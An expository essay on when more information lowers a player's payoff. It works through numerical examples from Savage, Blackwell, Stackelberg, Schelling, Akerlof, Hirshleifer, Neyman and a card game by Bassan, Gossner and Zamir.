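# When Knowing More Makes Players Worse Off: The Negative Value of Information in Strategic Interactions

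## The 1950s: what information is worth to one decision-maker, and what an opponent changes

The value of a piece of information is a person's expected payoff with it minus their expected payoff without it. When the payoff depends only on that person's decision and on facts that do not respond to it, free information never has a negative value. Statisticians had worked this out in detail by the mid-1950s. When the payoff also depends on other people's choices, the value can be negative. A firm can earn less because a rival knows the firm is well informed, a bargainer can get a better deal by being hard to reach, and public news can leave everyone worse off. Economists and political scientists have since studied such losses in insurance, second-hand markets, negotiation and war.

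In game theory, a game is any situation in which what each person gets depends on the others' choices as well as her own. Johari (2007), in *The basics*, lists the parts of a game as players, strategies, rules (which cover what the players know), outcomes and payoffs. For example, two truck drivers are in a game when they meet on a road wide enough for only one truck and each can go on or back up. A payoff is a number for how much a player likes an outcome. Each driver's payoff might be 2 for driving through while the other backs up, 1 for backing up while the other drives through, 0 if both back up and −10 for a collision. A strategy is a plan for every situation the player might face, such as "back up if the other truck is still moving, otherwise go on".

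An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. One driver going on while the other backs up is an equilibrium, because the driver who backs up would get −10 instead of 1 by going on, and the driver who goes on would get 0 instead of 2 by backing up. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits John von Neumann with the general definition of a game in 1928 and John Nash with proposing equilibrium as the general solution in 1951.

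The information structure of a game is who learns what before acting, and who knows that they learn it. On the narrow road, for example, one driver might be able to see round the bend, and the other driver might know this. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think she alone knows it. The fact becomes common knowledge when one student says it aloud.

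### Deciding alone

A lone decision-maker chooses an act *a* without knowing the state of the world *s*, and gets a payoff *u*(*a*, *s*). Before choosing, she may see a signal *x* that bears on the state. With E for an expected (probability-weighted average) value, the signal is worth

value of information = E[ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) given *x* ) ] − max over *a* of E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) ]

The term before the minus sign is her average payoff over the signals when she picks the best act for each one. The term after it is the highest average payoff she can get from one act fixed in advance.

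The statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, worked through the case of a man who can buy up to three pounds of grapes. The grapes may be poor, fair or excellent, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

| Pounds bought | Payoff if poor | Payoff if fair | Payoff if excellent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
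| 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

Without more information, he buys one pound and expects a payoff of 1. If the grocer lets him taste a few grapes first, the taste has five possible results, from 1 (the grapes are probably poor) to 5 (probably excellent). In the next table, each figure in the last two columns is the expected payoff after a given result multiplied by the probability of that result, in units of 1/128.

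| Result of tasting | Chance (in 128ths) | Best purchase | Payoff from best purchase | Payoff from one pound regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | none | 0 | −7 |
| 2 | 27 | 1 pound | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 32 | 1 pound | 32 | 32 |
| 4 | 27 | 2 pounds | 44 | 43 |
| 5 | 21 | 3 pounds | 74 | 49 |
| Total | 128 | | 161 | 128 |

Tasting raises his expected payoff from 1 to 161/128, or about 1.26, so the taste is worth about 0.26. If he could learn the quality for certain, his expected payoff would be 2.

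The last column shows why the value cannot be negative. A man who tastes the grapes and then buys one pound whatever he finds gets 128/128, the same as before. In every row, the best purchase does at least as well as buying one pound, so the total must too. The same argument works for any payoffs and any signal because, as Savage put it, "the person is free to ignore the observation."

This claim holds on average, but not in every case. One time in 128, the taste comes out at 5 but the grapes are poor. The man then takes home three pounds and gets a payoff of −6, whereas he would have lost only 1 without the taste.

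In *Comparison of Experiments*, the statistician Blackwell (1951) took up a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, in every decision problem, a person with A can attain any expected losses that she could attain with B. He compared this with sufficiency, which is defined without reference to decisions. A is sufficient for B if someone who has only A's result can produce a result as good as B's by adding random noise that does not depend on the true state. Blackwell proved that if A is sufficient for B, then A is more informative than B, but in 1951 he could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

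So adding noise to a signal never helps a lone decision-maker, whatever she wants. Suppose the grape buyer relies on a companion who tastes for him and reports only "low" (results 1 and 2), "middling" (3) or "high" (4 and 5). His best choice is to buy two pounds after "high" and one pound otherwise. His expected payoff is 152/128, and the report is worth 0.19 instead of 0.26.

Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. Adding noise cannot turn a test that picks out poor grapes into one that picks out excellent grapes, or the reverse. Savage's buyer would pay more for the test for excellent grapes, while a shopper who cares only whether grapes are poor would pay more for the other.

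The idea is older than these proofs. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and many philosophers know the result from I. J. Good's 1967 version. The result holds only under certain conditions. Savage discussed a sick man who would rather not learn whether his illness is fatal, and suggested that information that looks free may disturb its recipient's peace of mind. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that a person who is unsure whether she will revise her beliefs correctly can be right to refuse free evidence. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, argues that the principle also fails for people who can give only a range of probabilities for an event.

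For games, the condition that matters is instead that looking at something must not change it. This holds for grapes, which do not become worse because a customer is about to taste them, but an opponent may well act differently because someone is about to watch.

### Why a firm cannot just ignore what it sees

Two firms sell the same product. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If firm 1 makes *q*₁ units and firm 2 makes *q*₂, firm 2 earns *q*₂(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is largest when *q*₂ = (12 − *q*₁)/2. Similarly, firm 1's best output is (12 − *q*₂)/2.

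Suppose first that the firms choose their outputs simultaneously, as in the model that Wiese, in *Microeconomics*, dates to Cournot in 1838. In equilibrium each output must be the best response to the other, and only outputs of 4 and 4 satisfy both formulas. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

In Stackelberg's 1934 model, firm 1 instead chooses first and firm 2 sees the choice, and both firms know this. Firm 1 can work out that firm 2 will respond to any output *q*₁ by producing (12 − *q*₁)/2, so firm 1's profit will be *q*₁(12 − *q*₁)/2, which is largest at *q*₁ = 6. Firm 2 sees 6 and produces 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 for firm 1 and 9 for firm 2. Costs and demand are the same as before, but firm 2 has strictly more information. The value of that information to firm 2 is 9 − 16 = −7.

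The second firm loses about 44 per cent of its profit whenever demand is a straight line and the firms have equal, constant unit costs. Under the general formulas in Yi's lecture *Stackelberg game*, its profit falls from one ninth to one sixteenth of the same quantity. In this example, the firms' joint profit also falls, from 32 to 27, and only firm 1 and the customers gain.

Firm 2 cannot simply ignore the observation, as the grape buyer could. It could announce that it will make 4 units whatever it sees. If firm 1 believed this, firm 1's best output would be 4, and firm 2 would earn 16 again. But if firm 1 makes 6 anyway, firm 2 earns 8 by sticking to 4 units, which brings the price down to 2, and 9 by making 3 instead. Firm 2 will therefore make 3, and firm 1 knows it. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, describe the problem as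 the follower's inability to credibly ignore what it has seen.

"Firm 2 makes 4 regardless, and firm 1 makes 4" is technically an equilibrium, since neither firm gains by deviating alone. Game theorists usually exclude it by requiring each player's plan to be the best one after every possible earlier move, including moves the plan was supposed to prevent. They call an equilibrium that meets this requirement subgame perfect. The outcome with 6 and 3 qualifies, but the outcome with 4 and 4 fails because it rests on firm 2's empty announcement. Without some such rule, the value of information in a game can be ambiguous. As Bertschinger and colleagues point out, a game may have several equilibria both before and after the change in information, and the answer depends on which pair one compares.

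If firm 2 looks in secret, firm 1 thinks that the choices are simultaneous and makes 4. Firm 2 sees this, makes 4 as its best answer, and earns 16 as before. The secret look is worth nothing here because firm 2 had already predicted what it would see. If firm 1 had mistakenly made 5, the look would have been worth 0.25, because firm 2 would have made 3.5 and earned 12.25, rather than making 4 and earning 12.

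One more case separates the two effects completely. Suppose firm 1 wrongly believes that firm 2 is watching. Firm 1 makes 6, and firm 2, which sees nothing and suspects nothing, makes its usual 4 and earns 8. Firm 2's profit in all four cases is:

| | Firm 2 does not look | Firm 2 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 thinks nobody is watching, and makes 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 thinks firm 2 is watching, and makes 6 | 8 | 9 |

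Along each row firm 1's output is fixed, so firm 2 is in the position of the man with the grapes, and looking never costs it anything. The whole loss comes from the move down the table. Firm 1's response to being watched costs firm 2 eight units of profit, and the look itself then wins one back. Yi draws the same moral from the example: a player can end up earning less for being better informed, when everyone knows in advance that she will be. (Game theorists later proved, under stated conditions, that information nobody suspects a player of having cannot lower her expected payoff.)

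Information can make a player worse off even when it concerns only the state of the world and not a rival's move. Wheeler retells an example by the economist Martin Osborne, a game between two players, here called Ann and Ben. Ann can play safe and get 1, or she can trust Ben, which pays her 2 if he chooses a moderate option and nothing if he chooses either of two extreme ones. When Ann trusts him, the moderate option pays Ben 2, one extreme option pays him 3, and the other pays him 0. A coin toss decides which extreme option pays 3. When Ann plays safe, all of Ben's payoffs shrink, say to a quarter of these amounts.

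If neither Ann nor Ben knows how the coin fell, an extreme option is worth only 1.5 to Ben on average, so he takes the moderate one. Ann can rely on that, and both get 2. If Ben knows how the coin fell, and Ann knows that he knows, she can be sure he will choose the extreme option that gives him 3. She therefore plays safe and gets 1, and Ben gets 0.75. His knowledge lowers his payoff by 1.25 and hers by 1. If he had learned the result in secret, Ann would have trusted him to take the moderate option, and he would have got 3.

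Ben was trustworthy because he was ignorant. Game Theory 101 describes a general pattern in which ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible and private information can take that credibility away. Ben might promise Ann to stay moderate, but once he knows which extreme option pays 3, he has an incentive to break the promise.

### Schelling on visible ignorance

Firm 2 would pay up to 7 to lose its view of firm 1's output, provided that firm 1 knew about the loss. (Experimenters have since tested whether second movers in the laboratory decline to look.) Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had seen the same advantage in everyday negotiation. He was writing about the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, and his main claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*,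 Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, without having read the book itself, and then saw it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

His standard example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller sees the bet and would rather have $16,000 than no sale, the seller can do no better than accept $16,000. Like Firm 1's six units, the bet is a commitment, meaning a binding restriction on one's own later choices that others can observe.

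A commitment cannot influence someone who never learns of it, so a bargainer can gain from being unable to receive messages, provided the other side knows this. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer absolutely final. If each side knows what the other would really accept, the first to speak wins. If they bargain by letter instead, an offer binds its sender on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Suppose the buyer cannot receive letters, and the seller knows this. No message from the seller can stop the buyer from signing at $16,000, because the buyer will never read it. The seller has to assume that such a letter may already be on its way, and that a firm demand for $19,000 would only prevent the sale.

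Schelling added a variant in which commitments depend on special ceremonies. A bargainer who does not recognise the other side's ceremonies may gain from his ignorance if the other side fully appreciates it, because the other side then sees that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

The same defence works against threats. A racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he never finds at home, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he cannot reach the victim's family. Schelling suggested a law, which he called "perhaps impractical", that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, so that the kidnapper would have little chance of a ransom. A threat of mutual destruction does not work against an adversary too unintelligent to understand it. If tariff negotiators have instructions that cover only cheese and automobiles, and may not take notice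 of other goods, the other side cannot extort anything from them by threatening a punitive tariff on something else.

The kidnapper's victims lack a message, the dull adversary lacks understanding, and the tariff delegates lack authority more than knowledge. In each case, though, the benefit comes from what the opponent expects, as it did for firm 2. Schelling thought that real ignorance or disbelief might work better than pretence because it is more convincing.

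Schelling made his argument only in words. The small games at the end of his essay assume both players can see all the payoffs, so he never computed what ignorance was worth to a player. A later laboratory experiment, *Strategic ignorance in bargaining*, tested his conjecture and found that people making take-it-or-leave-it offers benefited from not knowing the true state.

Schelling also explained that the tactic fails unless the opponent can see the ignorance before he commits himself. If the sender can no longer withdraw his threat when the messenger arrives, the person who is out of town gains nothing by being away, and both sides lose. The letter-writers run a similar risk if each signs before hearing from the other. The buyer has then bound himself to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, so there is no sale, although the buyer would have been better off paying either price than losing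 the house.

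## 1970 and 1971: markets in which knowing more destroys trade

A sale that both sides want can fail even if neither has made a commitment. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) described a market where such sales fail because sellers know more about the goods than buyers do. Hirshleifer (1971) found in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that news can also destroy trade when everybody hears it at the same time.

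### The seller who knows her car

Suppose a used car is worth *v* dollars to its owner and 1.2*v* to a buyer, where *v* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1,000. Whatever *v* is, both sides can gain from a sale. If neither knows *v*, they will trade, because the car is worth 500 on average to the owner and 600 to the buyer. Any price in between suits both, and together they gain 100 on average.

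Now suppose the owner has driven the car for years and knows *v*, and the buyer knows that she does. If he offers a price *p* of up to 1,000, she accepts only when *v* is below *p*. The cars he can get at that price are worth *p*/2 on average to their owners and 1.2 × *p*/2 = 0.6*p* to him, so on average he would lose 40 per cent of what he paid. An offer above 1,000 would get him any car, but the average car is worth only 600 to him. So he makes no offer that an owner would accept, and no sale happens.

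If a buyer starts by offering 600, owners who value their cars at more than that won't sell. The remaining cars are worth 360 to him on average, so he cuts his offer to 360. More owners then withdraw, and his next offers are 216 and about 130. Akerlof described this sequence as "the bad driving out the not-so-bad driving out the medium", until no market is left.

Trade also fails in Akerlof's version, where quality runs from 0 to 2 and buyers value a car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. More generally, when quality is spread evenly from zero upwards and buyers value cars at *k* times the owners' value, a car offered at price *p* is worth *kp*/2 to buyers on average, so trade fails whenever *k* is below 2. The loss can be large, since at *k* = 1.9 no cars sell even though a sale would nearly double each car's value.

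The owner can lose out here, because the ignorant buyer can protect himself by staying away, which leaves her unable to sell her car. The table shows each side's average gain compared with no sale. The price is 550 in the first two cases and halfway between the two sides' values when both know *v*.

| Who knows *v* | Owner's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Owner, and the buyer does not suspect it | 151 | −121 |
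| Owner, and the buyer knows it | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

The owner's knowledge is worth about 101 to her if it is secret and −50 if the buyer knows she has it. If several buyers would otherwise have bid the price up to 600, she loses 100 when they know she is informed. Economists call this loss of trade adverse selection. It arises when one side is known to be better informed about what is traded. As the last row shows, giving the buyer more information restores trade in this market.

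The term comes from insurance, where the customer knows more than the insurer. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had difficulty buying medical insurance. If an insurer raises its price to cover the risk of older customers, the healthier ones drop out and the average cost per customer rises. There may be no price at which the insurer breaks even, although every customer would be willing to pay the average cost of their own care. Akerlof counted this as a major argument for Medicare, the public insurance programme for the elderly.

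Akerlof's evidence on insurance was weaker than his theory. In a 1956 survey, hospital insurance covered 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31 per cent of those over 65, as his theory would predict. But among men over 65, the insured spent $70 on medical care and the uninsured $80. If the people who expected to fall ill had been the ones buying policies, the insured should have spent more. Akerlof suspected that insurers were wary of older applicants, and he noted that group policies selected for health because they came with a job. The survey results may therefore reflect insurers' choice of customers more than customers' decisions to buy insurance.

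The theory lasted nonetheless. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) explained that year's economics prize, it called Akerlof's article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

### Why the seller cannot choose to stay ignorant

Knowing *v* costs the owner 100, but she cannot avoid this loss by choosing not to find out if inspection is free and invisible to buyers. Firm 2 had the same difficulty with its view of firm 1's output. Suppose buyers believe that the owner has not inspected the car, and competition makes them offer 600. If she secretly inspects it, she can sell it when it is worth less than 600 to her and keep it otherwise, which raises her expected payoff from 600 to 680. She will therefore inspect it. Buyers can work this out, so they never offer 600, and she ends up with a car worth 500 on average.

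If an inspection cost her more than 80, and the buyers knew this, she would skip it and sell for 600, which would leave her 100 better off than if the inspection were free.

Pavan and Tirole (2025), in *Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It*, study this problem in a general class of games in which one player secretly decides how much to learn before dealing with another. In what they call an expectation trap, the seller suffers because others expect her to be knowledgeable, even when the knowledge costs her nothing. She gains nothing by proving how thoroughly she has investigated. As with Schelling's visible ignorance, she would rather convince buyers that she is dumb or busy, or that learning would cost her a great deal. Pavan and Tirole also find that subsidizing trade can help these markets both by encouraging sales directly and by giving sellers less reason to investigate.

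The trap arises only if information makes the seller less likely to sell. In one version of their model, it does so when the gains from trade are large, because an ignorant seller would then accept the buyers' offer. When the gains are small, the offer is so low that she refuses it unless she has learned that her car is bad. Buyers then do not become more suspicious if she learns more.

Information can also create trade. Suppose half of all cars are worth nothing to their owners and 30 to a buyer, while the other half are worth 100 to their owners and 60 to a buyer. An owner who does not know which kind she has values her car at 50, and a buyer values it at 45, so they do not trade. If owners know which kind they have, and the buyer knows that they know, he can offer 15 and will get exactly the cars that are worth more to him than to their owners. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market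 for Lemons*, proved that better information for sellers can increase or reduce trade, because it makes buyers warier but can also make sellers more willing to sell. In his model, better information for buyers always increases trade, provided that demand falls as the price rises.

That last result may not hold in markets where a seller approaches buyers one at a time. Each buyer has to consider how many others have already turned the seller away, and those rejections are a worse sign the better informed the earlier buyers were. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) finds that better-informed buyers can lead to better or worse trades, depending on the kind of information they have.

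### Hirshleifer's corn

In Hirshleifer's model, everyone can judge the goods equally well. People are unsure only about something that will affect them all, such as next year's harvest, and markets work perfectly.

There is one good, corn, and there are many identical people. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the harvest is good, which has probability 0.6, or 80 if it is bad. Someone who eats *c*₀ now, and will eat *c*₁ after a good harvest or *c*₂ after a bad one, has an expected utility of

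ln *c*₀ + 0.6 ln *c*₁ + 0.4 ln *c*₂

The logarithms mean that an extra unit of corn matters less to someone who already has a lot. People can also trade claims, each promising one unit of corn next year if the harvest turns out a particular way. In equilibrium a good-harvest claim costs 0.3 units of present corn and a bad-harvest claim costs 0.5. Everyone is in the same position, so nobody wants to trade at those prices, and each person's expected utility is 9.5370.

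Now one person learns privately that the harvest will be good. His claim to 80 units after a bad harvest is worthless, but because only he knows this, he can still sell it for 40 units of present corn. He uses that corn to buy 133.3 more good-harvest claims, so next year he has 333.3 units instead of 200. If he learns instead that the harvest will be bad, he sells his 200 good-harvest claims for 60 units of present corn, buys 120 bad-harvest claims and ends up with 200 units instead of 80. Before he knows which news he will get, his expected utility is 10.2100.

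He can do better still by speculating. On learning that the harvest will be good, he puts his entire wealth, worth 200 units of present corn, into good-harvest claims at 0.3 each, and then tells everyone. The price jumps to 0.5, so his 666.7 claims are now worth 333.3 units of present corn. He sells half of them and eats 166.7 units now and 333.3 next year. If he speculates the same way when he learns that the harvest will be bad, his expected utility is 10.8830.

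Finally, suppose everyone hears the news at once. Prices change immediately, but people are still identical, so they have nobody to trade with. They eat what they would have eaten without the news, and their expected utility is still 9.5370.

| Who learns about the harvest early | Corn now | Corn after a good harvest | Corn after a bad harvest | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.5370 |
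| One person, who rearranges his claims | 100 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who also speculates | 166.7 or 250 | 333.3 | 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 80 | 9.5370 |

The news is worth as much to the one informed person as 40 per cent more corn in both years, or 96 per cent more if he speculates. It is worth nothing to the community, because it adds no corn and his gain comes out of other people's share. Hirshleifer concluded that people will spend too much on getting information early. He compared this to mining gold for use as money, where more gold only raises prices.

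The conclusion changes when people can use the news to decide what to produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now for 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose whether the extra corn comes only if the harvest is good or only if it is bad. At the original prices everybody invests for a bad harvest, because 2.5 bad-harvest claims are worth 1.25 units of present corn and 2.5 good-harvest claims only 0.75. Even someone who knows privately that the harvest will be good makes this choice, because he can still sell the bad-harvest claims for more, although he knows they will be worthless. Prices change only when the news is public, and everyone then invests for the harvest that will come.

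So public news now has some social value, but the private incentive to acquire news is still far larger than that value. In this example, public news raises each person's expected utility by about 0.007, while private news raises its owner's by about 0.67, even without speculation.

Economists had generally held that markets produce too little new knowledge, because inventors cannot capture all of its benefits. Hirshleifer pointed out that an inventor can also profit by betting on how the invention will change prices. Eli Whitney, for example, spent years trying to defend his cotton gin patent, with little success, when he could have speculated in cotton and cotton land. In a 1967 draft, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer said that governments should support industrial research less and industrial espionage more. By 1971 he was more cautious. Inventors often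 have little money to bet with, and many other things affect the price of cotton, so he could not say whether speculation would reward inventors too much or too little.

### News that comes before the insurance

In the corn example, public news is useless but harmless, because identical people have no reason to insure each other. Hirshleifer then considered people who start with different endowments. He argued that if they are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, they would pay a knowledgeable outsider *not* to reveal the truth before they trade.

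Suppose two farmers own fields on opposite sides of a hill. In a wet year the first harvests 100 and the second 20, and in a dry year it is the other way round. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what he has. If they agree in advance to split their combined harvest equally, each has 60 in either year, which gives him a utility of √60, or about 7.75.

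If a reliable forecast comes out before the farmers reach an agreement, they won't reach one, because the farmer who will harvest 100 has no reason to give 40 away. Before the forecast, each farmer faces an even chance of 100 or 20, so his expected utility is (√100 + √20)/2, or about 7.24, the same as from a sure income of 52.4. Each farmer would therefore give up as much as 7.6 of his 60 to keep the forecast from coming out.

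This is the Hirshleifer effect, the loss that occurs when public news arrives before people have insured each other against what it reveals. Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, points out that the economist Jacques Drèze had already seen that information could have negative value, and that Hirshleifer turned the argument into a model of a whole market.

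A less reliable forecast does less damage. If a forecast of "wet" is right three times in four, the farmers can still insure each other against the chance that it is wrong, but the terms now favour the first farmer. At competitive prices his crop is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80, and the second farmer's is worth 40. Each can exchange his crop for that amount, whatever the weather.

| Chance that the forecast is right | Income of the farmer it favours | Income of the other | Sure income worth as much to each beforehand |
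|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 75% | 80 | 40 | 58.3 |
| 90% | 92 | 28 | 55.4 |
| 100% | 100 | 20 | 52.4 |

Adding noise to the forecast helps both farmers, which reverses Blackwell's result for lone decision-makers. According to Hatchondo, the economist Edward Schlee found three kinds of economy in which better public information typically hurts everyone who trades after receiving it. In the first, the total is certain, as with the farmers, who always have 120 between them. In the second, some people do not mind risk. In the third, the whole economy behaves like a single person.

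The farmers also lose their insurance if only one of them sees a perfect forecast and the other knows he has seen it. The informed farmer would agree to share only in a year that is bad for him, so the other would infer from his willingness to sign that his own harvest will be 100, and would refuse. As in Akerlof's car market, private information prevents the trade, and both farmers are left with the equivalent of 52.4, just as they are under a public forecast. Telling the buyer about the car's quality would restore the sale, because the car is worth more to him whatever its quality, but telling the second farmer about the weather would not restore the insurance, which benefits both farmers only while neither knows who will need it.

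### When the loss can be avoided or outweighed

The forecast does no harm if the farmers sign their agreement before it comes out. People with different endowments then have no reason to object to the news, or to pay for it if they cannot use it in production. Hirshleifer thought this order more realistic, since people trade all the time and prices already reflect public information. Researchers have since proposed that AI agents avoid the same harm by striking bargains before they learn which of them is stronger.

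Two cases collected by Hatchondo suggest that people care about the order. In one survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, 57 per cent of those interviewed declined a free genetic test, and one reason they gave was fear of losing their health insurance. They may also have shared the reason Savage's sick man had for not wanting to know. In the other case, the US Federal Reserve normally announces interest rates on dates fixed in advance. Banerjee and Seccia found unusually heavy trading in interest-rate futures on the day before scheduled meetings, but none before two surprise cuts in January and April 2001. If some of the usual trading is insurance, the surprises left people without it. But the comparison includes only two surprise cuts, and the volume of trade does not show how much of it was insurance and how much was betting.

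News can also make up for the lost insurance if it helps people produce more. Suppose the forecast lets each farmer choose better seed and so harvest more in either kind of year. Without insurance, each needs an extra 6.7 units, about 11 per cent of his average harvest, to be as well off as he would be with insurance and no forecast. A forecast that raises harvests by more than this leaves the farmers better off even when it comes too early for them to insure each other.

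Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, model both effects in an economy where people cannot sign insurance contracts. Public information helps people insure themselves by letting them react better to what is coming. But it also makes it harder to pass risk on through the market, since everyone knows who has been unlucky. Gaballo and Ordoñez identify the conditions in which market insurance is better than self-insurance, and in those conditions public information is harmful even if it is free and precise. Even without the information, people provide too little insurance through the market, because each ignores the benefit to everyone else.

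Information can also help by reducing disagreement. In Hatchondo's model, rich people can bear more risk than poor people, so the poor ought to sell them risky shares. But nobody knows how many people are poor. A poor person guesses that many others are poor too, concludes that shares are cheap only because so many people need to sell, and holds on to his own. Rich people make the opposite mistake and buy too few. Better information brings their beliefs closer together and encourages the trades that insure the poor, but it also strengthens the Hirshleifer effect, and either effect can be larger. Hatchondo also reports that in Eckwert and Zilcha's model with production, information about risks that nobody can trade always has a positive value, since there is no insurance for it to destroy.

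Disagreement can also make people want too much public information. Hirshleifer's example was a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse will win might expect to make $90 by betting on it, too little to pay for the race himself. But several owners, each sure of his own horse, would be willing to share the cost. Hirshleifer thought this excess demand for information was probably more important in practice than people's wish to avoid news.

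Whether traders spend too much on private information is still an open question for each market. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026), in *(In)efficiency in Information Acquisition and Aggregation through Prices*, study markets in which traders first pay for information about an asset and then submit schedules stating how much they will buy at each price. A trader who acts on good information makes the price a better guide for others. She gets no reward for this, so she tends to learn too little and react too weakly to what she learns. However, errors in her information also move the price, which misallocates assets among other traders. She ignores this harm, so she also tends to learn too much and react too strongly. These two effects work in opposite directions.

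The balance depends on how traders respond to a higher price. If they buy less, as people usually do, the harm from errors outweighs the other effect and traders overreact to their information. If they buy more, because they take the higher price as a sign that the asset is good, the other effect is larger and they underreact. Pavan and colleagues stress that this differs fundamentally from Hirshleifer's result, in which people overspend on information that undermines insurance.

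A tax of a fixed percentage on every transaction, the obvious remedy for excessive speculation, does not work in their model. It changes how traders respond to prices, which was already efficient given how they use their information, but it does not change how they use that information. The best rate is therefore zero. When traders overreact, a tax that rises more than in proportion to the size of a trade works better, but the government must also tax spending on information. If it cannot observe that spending, it must instead let the tax rate depend on the total amount traded.

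## 1974 to 2020: known and secret information in games

The car owner gained from knowing her car's quality if buyers did not suspect that she knew, and lost if they did. A card game by the game theorists Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir has the same structure and needs much less arithmetic. Clara names a colour, red or black. David hears her and then names a colour too. They then turn over the top card of a shuffled pack. If only one player is right, that player gets 50. If both are right, they get 1 each. A player who guesses wrong gets nothing.

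Suppose neither has seen the card, and Clara says red. If David also says red, he has an even chance of getting 1, or 0.5 on average. If he says black, he has an even chance of getting 50, or 25 on average. He therefore says black, and each of them gets 25 on average.

Now suppose Clara looks at the card first and David watches her. She has no reason to mislead him, because she gets nothing for naming the wrong colour, whatever he does. She names the right colour, David repeats it, and they get 1 each.

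If she looks in secret, she again names the right colour, but David thinks she is guessing and contradicts her. She gets 50 and he gets nothing. So seeing the card is worth −24 to Clara as known information, which David knows she has, and +25 as secret information, which he does not suspect she has.

The payoffs also depend on who looks at the card. If David openly looks and Clara does not, she can only guess. He gets 1 when she is right and 50 when she is wrong, so his average rises to 25.5 while hers falls to 0.5. Clara knows that he has looked, but this does not harm him because he moves last and nobody can respond to him. If they both look, they both name the right colour and get 1 each, so showing the card to everyone lowers each player's payoff by 24.

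Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, used several such examples to show that nearly every combination of gains and losses is possible. Information can hurt both players, as when Clara openly looks, or help only the player who receives it, as when David does. It can help only the other player, as in the two-firm example, where firm 1 gains when firm 2 sees its output. It can also help both players. If Clara and David each got 50 when both were right and nothing otherwise, her open look would raise each player's average from 25 to 50.

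### Neyman's objection

The figure of −24 comes from comparing a game in which Clara has not seen the card with one in which she has. In both games, David knows whether she has seen it. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected that this comparison cannot measure the value of information, because Clara's knowledge and David's beliefs change together. He argued that we should treat both situations as parts of one larger game.

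One way to do this in the card game is to let chance decide whether Clara sees the card. Both players know how likely she is to see it, but only Clara knows whether she did. If she has not seen it, she picks each colour half the time. David should repeat her colour only if the probability that it is right is above 50/51, or about 98 per cent. Otherwise, the chance of winning 50 alone by picking the other colour is worth more to him than a likely 1. Clara's colour is that reliable only if her chance of seeing the card is above 49/51, or about 96 per cent.

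| Chance that Clara has seen the card | What David does | Clara's average if she has seen it | Clara's average if she has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 96% | Contradicts her | 50 | 25 |
| Above 96% | Repeats her colour | 1 | 0.5 |

Along each row, Clara does better if she has seen the card. Neyman proved more generally that, in the larger game, a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if her information becomes finer and everyone else's stays the same. Savage's argument for the lone decision-maker applies here because David's information does not change when Clara looks. His behaviour therefore cannot change either, and she can play as if she had not looked.

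As with firm 2, the loss comes from the move down the table, which lowers Clara's payoff by 24.5 if she has not looked. Looking then raises it by 0.5.

Neyman's argument convincingly explains where the loss comes from, but the loss is just as large for someone who has to decide in full view whether to become informed. If David will see whether Clara looks, she is choosing between the two original games, and she should pay up to 24 to avoid the second one. The theorem also covers a change in only one player's information, so it does not apply to Hirshleifer's public forecast, which both farmers hear.

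The advantage of looking secretly also disappears if everyone does it. Suppose many pairs play the game, and the Davids know how common cheating is but cannot tell which Claras cheat. As long as fewer than 96 per cent of the Claras look, each one gains 25 by looking. If looking is free, they will all do it, the Davids will repeat whatever they hear, and every Clara will get 1 instead of the 25 she would have had if none of them could look. Each Clara had good reason to look, given what the others did, and the owner of the used car faced the same problem.

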